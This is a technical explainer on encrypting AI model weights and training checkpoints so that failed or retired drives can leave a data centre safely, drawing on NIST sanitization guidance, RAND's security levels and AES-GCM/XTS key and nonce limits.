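# Encrypting AI model weights and checkpoints so that retired drives can leave the facility

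## What a retired drive may hold, and where encryption can be applied

Companies that train large AI models store them on ordinary hard disks and solid-state drives, often thousands in one data centre. When a drive fails, comes off lease or becomes too small to justify its rack space, somebody has to decide whether to let it leave the building, because it may still hold a model that was stored on it.

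Encryption can allow such drives to leave the facility. Before writing to the drive, software uses a secret key to turn the readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. If the key was never on the drive, the drive's next owner should get nothing useful from it. In practice, this depends mostly on which software encrypted the data and where the key went.

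### Weights and checkpoints

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. The US research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are worth stealing because they spare a thief the computing power, data and algorithmic work needed to develop a frontier model. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

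The calculations below use a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which is 2 bytes, so the weights take up 2 TB.

Training also leaves checkpoints, which are saved states of a run from which training can resume. Developers save them at intervals because long training runs crash often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. A checkpoint is usually larger than the weights alone because it also contains the numbers kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights at every step.

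Those extra numbers account for most of the size. In mixed-precision training, as *GoCkpt* (2025) describes it, the heavy matrix arithmetic runs in 16 bits, while the updates to the weights need 32-bit numbers to stay stable. So the optimizer keeps a second, 32-bit "master" copy of every weight. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the recent gradients and one of their squares, which practitioners call the first and second moments. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 12 for the other three numbers:

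2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

The example model's checkpoint is therefore 14 TB, seven times the size of its weights. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio as a minimum, and notes that leaving out the moments can make training spike or become noisy when it resumes. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for a checkpoint of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, or about 13 bytes per parameter.

The figure of 14 bytes per parameter depends on the optimizer and number format. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one buffer per parameter, while Adam keeps two. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a setup with Muon and 16-bit numbers throughout that needs only 4 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer state together. With that setup, a checkpoint of the example model would be closer to 4 TB. A real scheme is therefore best sized from what its own training code writes.

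### How much of a model fits on one drive

A 30 TB drive has room for fifteen copies of the example model's weights, or for two full checkpoints. Whether a drive actually holds a whole copy depends on how the data is laid out. During training, each GPU writes its own piece of the checkpoint, called a shard, and the shards usually go to a shared storage system that distributes them over many drives. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) found that the load was well balanced across GPUs and that the volume per GPU stayed nearly constant as models grew. If the storage system spreads one 14 TB checkpoint evenly over 1,000 drives, each drive gets about 14 GB. A server that runs the finished model, however, may cache all the weights on its local scratch drive.

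RAND gave several reasons not to judge the danger of a small portion of the weights, such as 14 GB out of 14 TB, by its raw size. Models cut down to 4 bits per weight perform decently, so a thief could take only 4 bits of each number. Many models are also mixtures of experts, built from parts that do not all run at once, and RAND thought that a portion of such a model, perhaps 25%, might already provide dangerous capabilities. It was unsure whether very small portions, such as 1%, were useful enough to need protecting, and warned that this assessment might change. It advised assuming that the "effective" size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, and preferably smaller than that.

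A 4-bit copy of the example model takes 0.5 TB, which is under 4% of a checkpoint. A thief who only wants to run the model has no use for the rest of the checkpoint. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is 125 GB.

RAND wrote this advice for setting limits on how fast data can leave a server that stores weights. One example limit was 400 KB per hour, at which 14 GB would take about four years to transfer. A technician can carry a drive out in a minute, so the cautions apply at least as strongly to drives.

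A drive from the 1,000-drive pool with a single share holds 0.1% of a checkpoint, well below the 1% that RAND was unsure about. But organisations tend to retire drives in batches, and ten drives from the pool hold 1% of the checkpoint, while 250 hold a quarter. A drive can also accumulate shares from many checkpoints, because it has room for some 2,000 of them and a deleted file's contents can remain until something overwrites them. If the storage system places each new checkpoint at random, a drive that has received a share of 100 checkpoints will have held close to 10% of the model's parameters, taken from different points in training. It is unclear how useful this mix would be to a thief, but it would be unwise to release drives on the assumption that it is useless, so spreading the data thinly does not replace encrypting it.

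### Why drives leave, and how organisations sanitize them

Some drives leave the facility because they have failed, and a manufacturer that replaces a drive under warranty commonly wants the old one back. Others may leave inside a server sent out for repair. Leased equipment goes back to its owner when the lease ends. Working drives that have become too small or too slow can go to a reseller, a charity or a recycler.

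There is a market for retired drives that still work. The Circular Drive Initiative (2024), an industry group that promotes the reuse of drives, reported that 87% of 117,000 decommissioned and sanitized drives were suitable for reuse. Many owners shred their drives anyway. The storage industry association SNIA (2022) estimated that tens of millions of drives are destroyed each year, and listed perceived data security risks among the barriers to reuse.

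Sanitization is the general term for making the data on a drive infeasible to recover. The standard US reference on it is a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set out three methods:

- **Clear** replaces the data everywhere that a user can address, typically by overwriting it through the drive's normal read and write commands. It protects against simple attempts at recovery through the same interface.
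- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and leaves the drive potentially reusable. It usually relies on special commands built into the drive.
- **Destroy** makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves nothing that can store data again. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it does not count, because parts of it may remain readable in a laboratory.

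NIST published the final edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025. According to the release note, the guidelines leave the details of most techniques to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883.

Clear and purge differ greatly on solid-state drives. These drives contain more memory than the user can access, and they move data around internally to even out wear, so an overwrite may miss some of the old contents. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which 900 GB is available to the user. The remaining 124 GB could hold nearly nine of the 14 GB shares in the earlier example.

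Purging deals with those hidden areas but, like overwriting, it needs a working drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept that destruction may be the only option when a drive has failed and the other methods cannot be applied effectively. A destroyed drive cannot be returned under warranty, and unless the organisation destroys it on site, it must trust whoever does. Blancco, which sells data-erasure software and so has an interest in the point, describes a 2019 case in Japan involving a recycling firm contracted to destroy decommissioned government hard drives. An employee stole and resold 18 of the drives, with 27 TB on them, before they could be destroyed.

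### Four places to encrypt

Data passes through several layers of software and hardware between a training program and a drive, and any of them can encrypt it. The choice of layer determines who holds the key and what remains readable.

| Where encryption happens | Who holds the key | What stays in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| In the drive | The drive itself | Everything on its way to the drive; also whatever the drive returns to a host once unlocked |
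| In the volume or file system | The server's operating system, often with an encrypted copy of the key on the same drive | Data in the server's memory; partitions outside the encrypted volume; with file-system encryption, often file sizes and some other metadata |
| In the storage service | The service, or a key management service that it calls | Data on the machine that sends it and inside the service |
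| In the application | The developer, outside the storage system | Memory of the programs that encrypt and decrypt; file names and sizes; anything that other programs write |

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with a key held inside it, and the user cannot switch this off. This allows a very fast form of purging called cryptographic erase, in which the drive destroys its key and leaves the ciphertext behind. But until then the key stays in the drive, and if the owner never set a password, the drive decrypts its contents for any computer it is plugged into. A dead drive cannot carry out the erase command, and even with a working drive, the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command properly.

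With **volume or file system encryption**, the server's operating system encrypts a whole disk volume, or individual files and directories, before the data reaches the drive. A dead drive is then less of a worry, because it never handled that data in plaintext. But volume encryption commonly stores its key in a header on the same drive, encrypted under a password or a second key. If the password is weak, or the second key is also on the drive, the protection is weak too. Anyone who takes over the running server can also read the mounted volume.

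**The storage service.** A cloud provider's object store, or the storage software in a company's own cluster, can encrypt data as it arrives and write only ciphertext to the drives. Teams that write files then don't have to encrypt them, but the service's operator has access to the plaintext and sometimes to the keys. Control of the keys matters to cloud customers because they have no access to the physical drives, and Chandramouli and Hibbard think cryptographic erase may be the only viable way to sanitize this kind of storage.

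The application that saves the checkpoint can encrypt it before writing it. The file system, network, storage service and drive then all handle ciphertext, and none of them needs the key.

The main advantage of encrypting at the application layer is that a failed drive doesn't need an erase command, because it holds only ciphertext, even in a solid-state drive's hidden areas. A failed drive can therefore go back to the manufacturer, and a working one can go to a reseller. Encryption by the file system or the storage service can offer the same advantage, as long as the key stays off the drive. Application-layer encryption also keeps the plaintext from the storage system and its administrators.

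Application-layer encryption covers only the files that the application writes, whereas a self-encrypting drive also covers logs, crash dumps and files that a researcher copied to the wrong directory. Application-layer encryption also has to be in place from the start. If a drive stores plaintext for a month before anyone switches encryption on, some of that data may survive in areas that overwriting can't reach. Using self-encrypting drives underneath application-layer encryption is a sensible way to protect what the application misses.

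When one drive out of 1,000 fails, the organisation usually cannot destroy the key to its contents, because the other 999 hold live data encrypted under the same key. Once the failed drive leaves the organisation's control, it cannot be recalled, and its data is protected only while that key, still in use on the other drives, stays secret. NIST's final guide addresses when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable for cryptographic erase.

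### The keys and the hardware around them

These schemes normally use two kinds of key. A data key encrypts the weights or the checkpoint, and a wrapping key encrypts data keys. A wrapped data key can be stored beside its file without exposing the contents, as long as the wrapping key stays secret.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them on request. A program sends it a wrapped data key and gets back the usable one, but the wrapping key never leaves the device. A key management service is the software, usually backed by HSMs, that controls who may make such requests and logs each one. RAND regarded a key management system as a fairly basic measure, placing it at the second of its five security levels.

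The data key must be in a computer's memory at some point for the weights to be used. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine that is isolated by hardware and has encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Before the enclave receives a key, the hardware can produce an attestation, a signed report of which software is running in the enclave and on which processor.

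*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, proposes that data arrive encrypted from its origin and be decrypted only inside the AI chip. Current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the isolation of the chip's memory still depends on an enclave in the server's main processor, and the vendors' own threat models exclude physical attacks.

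## What must be true before an encrypted drive may leave

The argument for releasing an encrypted drive has three premises and a conclusion:

- The drive only ever received sensitive data as ciphertext.
- Nobody can get anything useful out of that ciphertext without the key.
- Nobody who gets hold of the drive can get hold of the key, now or at any time while the weights still matter.
- Therefore the data on the drive is worthless to its next owner.

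All three premises have to hold. Even with a flawless cipher, the weights are exposed if a crash dump on the same drive contains them in plaintext. They are also exposed if the key turns up in a public code repository two years later, no matter how well the owner recorded every write. The owner can check the drive's history and the choice of cipher before the drive leaves, but whether the key stays secret depends partly on how the organisation behaves for years afterwards, which the owner can only predict.

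In the July 2025 draft of the NIST guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an attacker such as a nation state can use the laboratory techniques that purging has to withstand. This seems the right standard for model weights, because a seller cannot choose who ends up with a drive, and a government that wants a developer's models can buy one from a reseller.

Under the draft's definition, a drive sent out for maintenance remains under the organisation's control if the repair contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data. A drive exchanged under warranty does not, because it never comes back. A contract cannot physically stop an engineer from copying a drive, though, so an owner of valuable weights may prefer to apply the full test to repairs as well.

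### The drive only ever received ciphertext

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out cryptographic erase for a drive that stored sensitive data before encryption was switched on, unless the drive was sanitized in between. They also rule it out if nobody knows whether this happened. If a drive came from another cluster, or spent its first month in a test server that kept no records, its owner therefore cannot rely on cryptographic erase, however good the current encryption software is.

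This is consistent with the draft, under which an organisation should start by assuming that a drive contains information as sensitive as the system it served. A scratch drive from a training server would then count as having held weights until the records show otherwise.

Application-layer encryption makes this premise harder to establish, because other programs can still write plaintext to the drive. A drive with a thousand encrypted checkpoint shards and one plaintext cache file is like a partly sanitized drive, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against partial sanitization wherever a whole-drive method is possible. One of their reasons is that data can spill into places the owner did not intend. For example, when a drive detects a failing block, it stores the data elsewhere and stops using the old block. The old block may keep its contents, but the server can no longer read or overwrite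 it through normal commands. This doesn't matter if the block held ciphertext, but deleting the cache file won't remove any part of it left there.

The final edition of the guide apparently keeps this requirement. According to a summary by BitRaser, a vendor of data-erasure software, the guide allows cryptographic erase only where all the sensitive data on the device is encrypted, and requires other methods for any plaintext.

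### The ciphertext is useless without the key

According to the draft, the work needed to read the data without the key depends on whichever is weaker, the key or the cipher and its mode of operation (the method for applying a cipher to data longer than one block). BitRaser reports that the final edition calls for at least 128 bits of security strength. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

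Nobody will break a sound scheme by guessing, then, but plenty of schemes are unsound. An appendix to the draft lists what Chandramouli and Hibbard would want to know about a drive that offers cryptographic erase, and most of the questions carry over to software:

- **How unpredictable was the source of the key?** A 256-bit key is only as good as the random numbers behind it. If a faulty generator starts from one of 2⁴⁰ possible states, an attacker who can test a billion a second will find the key within about 18 minutes.
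- **Which mode does the cipher run in?** The appendix excludes electronic codebook mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and so lets patterns show through.
- **How strong is the wrapping?** If the owner relies on destroying a wrapping key, the wrapping should be as strong as the erase is meant to be.

How the data key is wrapped matters even when nobody destroys anything. If the wrapped key is stored beside the file, it leaves on the drive too, and an attacker can attack either one. Suppose the scheme encrypts its files with a 256-bit symmetric key but wraps that key with RSA, a public-key method. A large enough quantum computer could break the RSA, whereas no known quantum attack comes close to breaking the symmetric cipher. Nobody has such a computer today, but the owner of a released drive can keep it in case one is built.

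Each key should also encrypt only a limited amount of data. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) describes new limits for XTS-AES, the mode that most self-encrypting drives use. Earlier versions of the standard, IEEE 1619, allowed essentially unlimited data under one key. The 2025 revision recommends at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) and requires at most 256 TiB. Under the recommended limit, a full 30 TB drive needs 28 keys, and one 14 TB checkpoint needs 13. An operator who had encrypted all 30 PB of the 1,000-drive pool under one XTS key would need at least 107 keys to meet the required limit.

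Their slides describe the danger as brute-force discovery of the key, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 trillion years above. The more usual concern is that, as the volume of encrypted data grows, two blocks may match inside the cipher by chance, which would leak a little about their contents. At 256 TiB, the chance of even one match is roughly one in two trillion, so an older drive that exceeds the new limits is unlikely to be readable without the key. But the revision shows that the rules can change during a drive's life, and an organisation can re-encrypt only the drives it still has.

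### NIST's conditions on the key

By the draft's definition, an owner can perform cryptographic erase by destroying either the data key or the wrapping key that protects it.

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest considering cryptographic erase when the owner:

- encrypted all the data in question before storing it, including virtualized copies;
- knows where on the drive the key sits, and can sanitize that place;
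- sanitizes every copy of the key;
- can sanitize the wrapping keys, if there are any;
- can identify and use the drive's own commands for the erase.

These conditions suit a key stored in the drive. If the application encrypts the data and the key never touches the drive, the drive's commands and the key's location on it no longer matter. But sanitizing every copy of the key becomes much harder, because the copies are in the key management service, its replicas and backups, and the memory of any program that has used the key.

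A key backed up outside the drive, or lodged with a third party (escrow), could later be used to decrypt the data. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise against trusting cryptographic erase in such cases unless the organisation is highly confident in how and where the outside copies were stored and managed. Those copies should have their own sanitization policy. They also advise caution with software encryption products, which typically leave keys in the file system or elsewhere on the drive. Unless the organisation is confident that the keys were protected and that it has destroyed every copy, it should use a second sanitization method too.

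Old wrapped copies of a key are easy to overlook. The appendix includes a question about what happened to earlier versions of a key each time the drive rewrapped it, and this matters for checkpoint files too. Suppose an organisation replaces its wrapping key every year and rewraps the data key in each file's header. On a solid-state drive, the old header may survive in an area that the server can't reach. Anyone who later obtains last year's wrapping key could use it to unwrap the data key from that header, so destroying the data key requires destroying last year's wrapping key as well.

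The final edition changed this part of the guide. According to NIST's release note, Chandramouli and Hibbard let owners destroy more types of key for this purpose, moved the scattered advice into one section, and based the key-destruction advice on ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard where the process is called zeroization. They also clarified when using externally managed keys is "potentially acceptable".

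BitRaser gives a more discouraging summary of the same section, warning that cryptographic erase may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up, escrowed or externally stored the keys. The two accounts are compatible, since NIST neither rules out external keys nor automatically approves them. The exact conditions are in section 3.2 of the final guide. An organisation that wants to claim compliance should check its design against that text, not the draft, which NIST has withdrawn.

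Drives are also starting to use keys stored elsewhere. SNIA (2024) described a feature called Key Per I/O, in which each write command can use a different key. The keys are stored in a key management appliance, and the drive keeps its copies only while it has power. The feature is meant for erasing one person's data from a drive that many people share. An unplugged drive would also contain no usable key, even if it is too broken to carry out an erase command. But the keys remain in the appliance, so somebody still has to destroy them there or keep them secret.

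### When other drives still need the key

Suppose a drive from the 1,000-drive pool fails and the manufacturer wants it back. The first two premises hold, but the other drives still use the data key, so no one will destroy it for one warranty claim.

If the drive goes back anyway, the organisation has released ciphertext and committed to keeping the key secret. That may be reasonable, but it is not a cryptographic erase, and a sanitization certificate that listed it as one would be false.

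It is unclear whether NIST's framework allows an encrypted drive to be released while its key is still in use. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard would consider disposal without sanitization only if disclosing the data would harm neither the organisation nor anyone else. Their example is an unopened DVD of mass-produced software, which is very different from model weights. The passage on backups allows some copies of a key to survive, given enough confidence in how they are managed, but a key that servers use every day is more exposed than a backup in a safe. The final edition's clause on externally managed keys is the likeliest basis for allowing the release, but an organisation should check that it covers a key still in use before relying on it.

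An intruder with lasting control of a server that decrypts the weights doesn't need an old drive to steal them, but a limit on outgoing data can make this much slower than stealing the key. RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 KB per hour. At that rate, a 4-bit copy of the example model (0.5 TB) would take more than 140 years to leave the network, while a 256-bit key (32 bytes) would take about a third of a second.

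Limits on outgoing data protect weights because they are large. If a thief already has a released drive with a complete encrypted copy, such as a scratch drive from a server that ran the model, only the key has to get out, and a key is small enough to pass those limits. Keys can also leak without a break-in, for example in a log file that an engineer attaches to a support ticket.

Time makes the promise harder to keep. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a key has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, independently of other years. The chance that it leaks at some point in *n* years is

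1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5% after five years and 10% after ten. Releasing more drives doesn't change this figure, but it does change what a leak exposes, because one key may open shards on every drive that left during those years. An attacker who collects retired drives from a particular developer is in a much better position than someone who happens to buy one.

The owner has to estimate how many years the data will stay sensitive. The draft lists this as a factor in sanitization decisions but doesn't suggest a figure for any kind of data. Weights are sensitive for at least two reasons, which fade at different rates. Their commercial value falls as competitors catch up. But if the model could help somebody build a weapon, it can still do so after better models exist, and the danger falls only as defences improve or the same help becomes available elsewhere. It would be unwise to assume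 that weights stop mattering when the developer stops selling access to them.

### Three states of the key at release

What the organisation can honestly claim about a drive depends on the state of its keys on the day it leaves.

| State of the key | Who could still decrypt the drive | What the release amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Anyone who obtains the key from the live systems or their backups | A promise to keep the key secret, with no fixed end |
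| Only in backup | Anyone who obtains and restores the backup | A promise to keep the backup secret until it expires or somebody destroys it |
| Destroyed everywhere | Nobody, if the cipher is sound and the destruction was complete | Cryptographic erase, provided that NIST's other conditions also hold |

A key is most exposed while it is in use, because programs repeatedly request it. Each training job that resumes from the checkpoint loads the data key into its memory, which creates another opportunity for a mistake. A hardware security module (HSM) protects only the wrapping key from such mistakes.

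A key is **only in backup** when no running system can use it but somebody could restore it. For example, the organisation may have deleted a checkpoint and removed its data key from the key management service, while last month's backup of the service still contains the key. Leaks from running programs should then stop, provided no program still has the key in memory. An insider with access to the backups can still restore the key, and an administrator can restore it by mistake during a recovery. This category also includes keys that the management software lists as deleted but an administrator can still recover.

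This promise often has an end date, unlike a promise about a key in use. If the backups expire after 90 days, the organisation can lock the drive in a cage for 90 days and then release it with no key left to protect. That delay matters little for a drive going to a reseller, but a warranty claim may have a deadline that doesn't allow it.

A key counts as **destroyed everywhere** when no copy of it exists in usable or recoverable form. If every surviving copy of a data key is wrapped, the organisation can destroy all the wrapping keys that could open those copies instead of finding each one. This also destroys access to everything else under those wrapping keys, so it only works if the organisation planned which files would share one.

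Nobody can confirm the result of a cryptographic erase by examining the drive, because the ciphertext looks the same whether or not a key exists somewhere. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge in the draft that cryptographic erase leaves the data untouched, so assurance has to come from checking how the encryption and the erase were done. According to BitRaser, the final edition requires detailed records of the device, the encryption settings, how the organisation handled the keys, and any errors. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitization among the open questions.

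One drive can hold data in all three states. For example, a pool drive might hold shards from 100 checkpoints, each encrypted under its own key. If the organisation has destroyed 90 of those keys, has nine left only in backups, and is using the last for the current training run, the drive has to be judged by the key still in use.

The data on a drive can also become unreadable after the drive has left, once the run is over and the organisation destroys the last copy of the key. The organisation can destroy the key sooner if it re-encrypts the surviving copies of the data under a new one, or avoid the wait by giving each drive its own key. But destroying the official copies of a key does not protect the data if another copy has already leaked.

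### What guidance for AI developers adds

General rules on storage media do not specifically address model weights. Guidance for AI developers does, but it mostly covers storing and using weights inside the facility.

RAND's five security levels can be used to specify which attackers must not get the key. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 opportunistic professionals. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state-level attackers, and level 5 those attackers' top-priority operations. The buyer of a single used drive might belong at level 2. At level 3, the owner has to consider an employee who knows where the drives go and how to request a key. At levels 4 and 5, the owner can reasonably assume that somebody is collecting the drives and is willing to wait.

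RAND also recommended centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. A drive at a reseller is outside those systems, so the recommendation rules out releasing it if ciphertext counts as a copy of the weights, and doesn't apply otherwise. Thiergart and colleagues propose decrypting data only inside the AI chip, which would make it more credible that the key stays secret. Current chips fall short of this, so a drive released today cannot rely on it.

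In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries advised organisations to encrypt model weights at rest and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) for decryption on demand. They also advised deleting models and keys irretrievably once a process that exposes them has finished. An organisation that does both is well placed to release drives, but neither measure covers a drive that fails while the process is still running.

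*AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and its partners, comes closer to answering the question. It advises organisations to erase a functional drive that has stored AI data before repurposing or decommissioning it. It lists cryptographic erase, block erase and overwriting as examples of secure methods, and refers readers to NIST's guide for choosing one. The advice covers only functional drives, so it does not apply to the failed drive from the pool.

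## Encrypting weight and checkpoint files

The failed drive from the 1,000-drive pool is a candidate for release only if the training software encrypted every shard before writing it. Encrypting the shards securely is harder than calling an encryption library, because many machines write at the same time, jobs crash and restart from an earlier state, and an attacker may study the ciphertext for years after the drive leaves.

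### From a checkpoint to ciphertext

Suppose that 1,000 servers (hosts) each write a 14 GB shard of the example model's checkpoint. Each host could proceed as follows:

1. It cuts the shard into chunks of, say, 4 MiB, which makes 3,338 chunks. It can then encrypt the shard piece by piece, without holding a second copy of it in memory. A program that later needs one tensor (one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model) can decrypt only the chunks that contain it.
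2. It draws a new 256-bit data key from a secure random number generator, for this shard and this save only.
3. It encrypts every chunk and computes an authentication tag for it, a short value that lets a reader detect any change to the chunk.
4. It sends the data key to the key management service for wrapping, and stores the wrapped key with the shard or in a separate index.
5. It asks the service to unwrap the stored key, reads some chunks back and decrypts them. Only then does it erase the plaintext key from its memory.
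6. To restore the checkpoint, a host requests the data key again, checks each chunk's tag and passes the numbers to the training program only if the tag is right.

The test in step 5 is worth the effort because encryption adds a new way to lose a checkpoint. If nobody can unwrap the key, even the owner can't decrypt the file.

With 1,000 hosts, this procedure sends 1,000 wrapping requests for every save. A coordinator could instead generate one random key for the whole checkpoint and have the service wrap it once. Each host would then derive its shard's key with a key derivation function, which turns a key and a label such as "shard 17" into a new key. The owner would have only one key to destroy when the checkpoint is no longer needed, but a leak of that key would expose all 1,000 shards. If the index is kept on separate storage, a retired drive doesn't hold even the wrapped keys.

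### AES-GCM and AES-XTS

AES, the standard symmetric cipher, encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, so a chunk of 4 MiB needs a mode of operation.

AES-GCM is the usual mode for files. For each message (here, one chunk), the program supplies the key and a nonce, a 12-byte number that it must never use twice with the same key. GCM attaches a 32-bit counter to the nonce and encrypts the two together, which gives 16 bytes of apparently random keystream. It repeats this, raising the counter by one each time, until the keystream covers the whole message. It then XORs the keystream with the plaintext, which flips every plaintext bit where the keystream has a 1. Last, it computes the tag from the ciphertext and any associated data, which stays readable but which nobody can alter undetected.

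GCM's counter limits each message to 2³² blocks of 16 bytes, or 64 GiB, minus two blocks that GCM uses for other purposes. A 14 TB checkpoint is 203.7 times that size, so it needs at least 204 messages.

AES-XTS suits drives and disk volumes, where a sector has no spare room for a nonce or a tag. It uses the sector's position in place of a nonce, and the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext. But if a host overwrites one checkpoint with the next under the same key, any 16-byte block that hasn't changed produces the same ciphertext. A buyer who recovers both versions from a solid-state drive's hidden areas can see which blocks changed, though not what they contain. And because XTS has no tag, a damaged or altered block decrypts to garbage numbers, which the training program may load without reporting an error. GCM is therefore the better choice for files that an application encrypts. A self-encrypting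 drive can still run XTS underneath.

### What a repeated nonce gives away

If a program encrypts two chunks, P₁ and P₂, with the same key and the same nonce, it uses the same keystream for both. Anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts, C₁ and C₂, cancels the keystream out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

For two versions of the same weights, this shows little beyond which bits changed. But an attacker who knows one of the plaintexts can recover all of the other, and parts of a checkpoint are easy to guess. Adam's running averages start at zero, so a checkpoint saved before the first training step may contain long runs of zeros, and encrypting zeros produces the keystream itself. A model fine-tuned from a published one may contain entire layers the developer never changed.

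Parallel writers can easily repeat nonces. Suppose all 1,000 hosts share one data key and number their chunks from zero, using the number as the nonce. Chunks with the same number then have the same nonce in every shard. If an attacker can guess the plaintext of chunk 0 in one shard, they can decrypt chunk 0 in the other 999.

A resumed job can repeat nonces too. Suppose a job keeps its nonce counter in the checkpoint, crashes at step 10,000 and goes back to the checkpoint from step 9,000. This restores the old counter, so the next save encrypts different data with nonces the job has already used. Even if the new save overwrites the old one, a solid-state drive may keep both.

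A repeated nonce also lets an attacker work out the secret value that GCM uses to compute its tags, and then forge chunks. Forgery doesn't help someone who only wants to read a retired drive, but an intruder in the cluster could use it to alter checkpoints unnoticed.

Gueron (2025), in *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)*, proposes a way to make repeated nonces very unlikely. His scheme takes a random 24-byte nonce and derives a new AES key from a 32-byte root key. He submitted the draft to the IETF, which develops internet standards. In an earlier version, he argued that programs can prevent repeats with a counter, but that tracking counters is often burdensome or error-prone.

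The procedure above avoids the problem more simply, because a nonce only has to be unique under its own key. Every shard gets a new key at every save, so two hosts can't use the same nonce under the same key. If a host crashes halfway through a save, it must draw a new key when it retries. Google's *Ich möchte große Dateien oder Datenstreams verschlüsseln*, a German-language guide to its encryption library Tink, recommends a similar method for most files, deriving a key for each file and encrypting the file in segments of about 1 MB.

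Within one shard, the host could use the chunk number as the nonce. However, Fábrega, Len and colleagues point out in *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption* that FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, allows only a few ways of choosing nonces. The structured nonces in Tink don't qualify, and many validated modules don't let the caller choose a nonce at all. An organisation that needs FIPS compliance can let the module generate random 12-byte nonces. With 3,338 chunks under one key, the chance of any nonce repeating is about 1 in 10²².

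The AES-GCM-SIV variant tolerates mistakes with nonces better because it also uses the message to determine the keystream. Plakar (2025), which makes backup software, published a cryptographic audit that recommended this variant for its 64 KB chunks. The audit noted that encrypting the same message twice gives the same ciphertext, which is harmless if every chunk has its own key. If chunks share a key, a buyer could tell which chunks of two checkpoints were identical. The program also has to hold a whole chunk in memory before encrypting it, which is easy at 4 MiB.

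### How much data one key can encrypt

Even when used correctly, a key becomes less secure as it encrypts more data. The table applies the main limits to the 14 TB checkpoint, encrypted in 4 MiB chunks.

| Limit | Size | What it means for the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GCM, length of one message | 64 GiB | At least 204 messages |
| GCM with random nonces, messages per key | 2³² | 1,286 checkpoints per key |
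| GCM, total data per key | 2⁴⁹ blocks, about 9 PB | 643 checkpoints per key |
| XTS, recommended maximum per key | 1 TiB | 13 keys per checkpoint |
| XTS, required maximum per key | 256 TiB | 20 checkpoints per key |

The limit of 2³² messages keeps the chance that two random nonces coincide below 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. Fábrega and colleagues attribute this limit to NIST and note that modern workloads can easily reach it. Smaller chunks use it up faster. With 64 KiB chunks, the same key would last for only 20 checkpoints.

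With 4 MiB chunks, a key reaches its limit on total data before its nonce limit. Fábrega and colleagues calculate that after 2⁴⁹ blocks, an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random noise exceeds 2⁻³². A host that checked only the nonce limit would therefore use a key for twice as long as it should. Exceeding the data limit isn't disastrous. By the same formula, the advantage after 1,286 checkpoints is still only about one in 540 million, and an attacker who can tell ciphertext from noise is still far from reading the weights. A host that draws a new key for every 14 GB shard stays about 640,000 times below the limit and can ignore it.

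IEEE 1619 sets the limits for XTS. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, NIST is revising its XTS guidance to approve those limits, and most self-encrypting drives may need changes as a result.

NIST is also revising its GCM recommendation, which dates from 2007. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments on the GCM and GMAC Block Cipher Modes*, which closed in March 2025, NIST asked whether it should adapt GCM to a cipher with larger blocks, endorse a method for generating nonces and keys, or do both. It still had no draft when it published its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in June, but it announced that it would drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposed a wider variant, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and up to 2⁶⁴ messages per key. A checkpoint format that uses full 128-bit tags and records its cipher and version should be able to follow these changes without a redesign.

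### Tying each chunk to its place

A valid tag shows that nobody has changed a chunk since a key holder encrypted it, but not that it is the right chunk. If each chunk is stored with its own random nonce, a fault in the storage system could swap two chunks of a shard or lose the last hundred, and every remaining chunk would still pass the check.

To prevent this, the host can put the training run, step, shard, chunk number and a last-chunk flag into each chunk's associated data. A reader supplies the values it expects, and decryption fails if any differ. IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft format for encrypted files, uses a block number and a last-block flag in this way to detect substituted, reordered, missing or added blocks.

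The run and step belong there even if every shard has its own key. Someone could replace a shard and its wrapped key with the versions from an earlier save. The key would unwrap and all the tags would be correct, but a reader expecting step 10,000 would detect that the shard came from step 9,000. This protects the training run more than the retired drive, since a buyer cannot put anything back into the cluster. It still belongs in the design because adding it later means rewriting every file.

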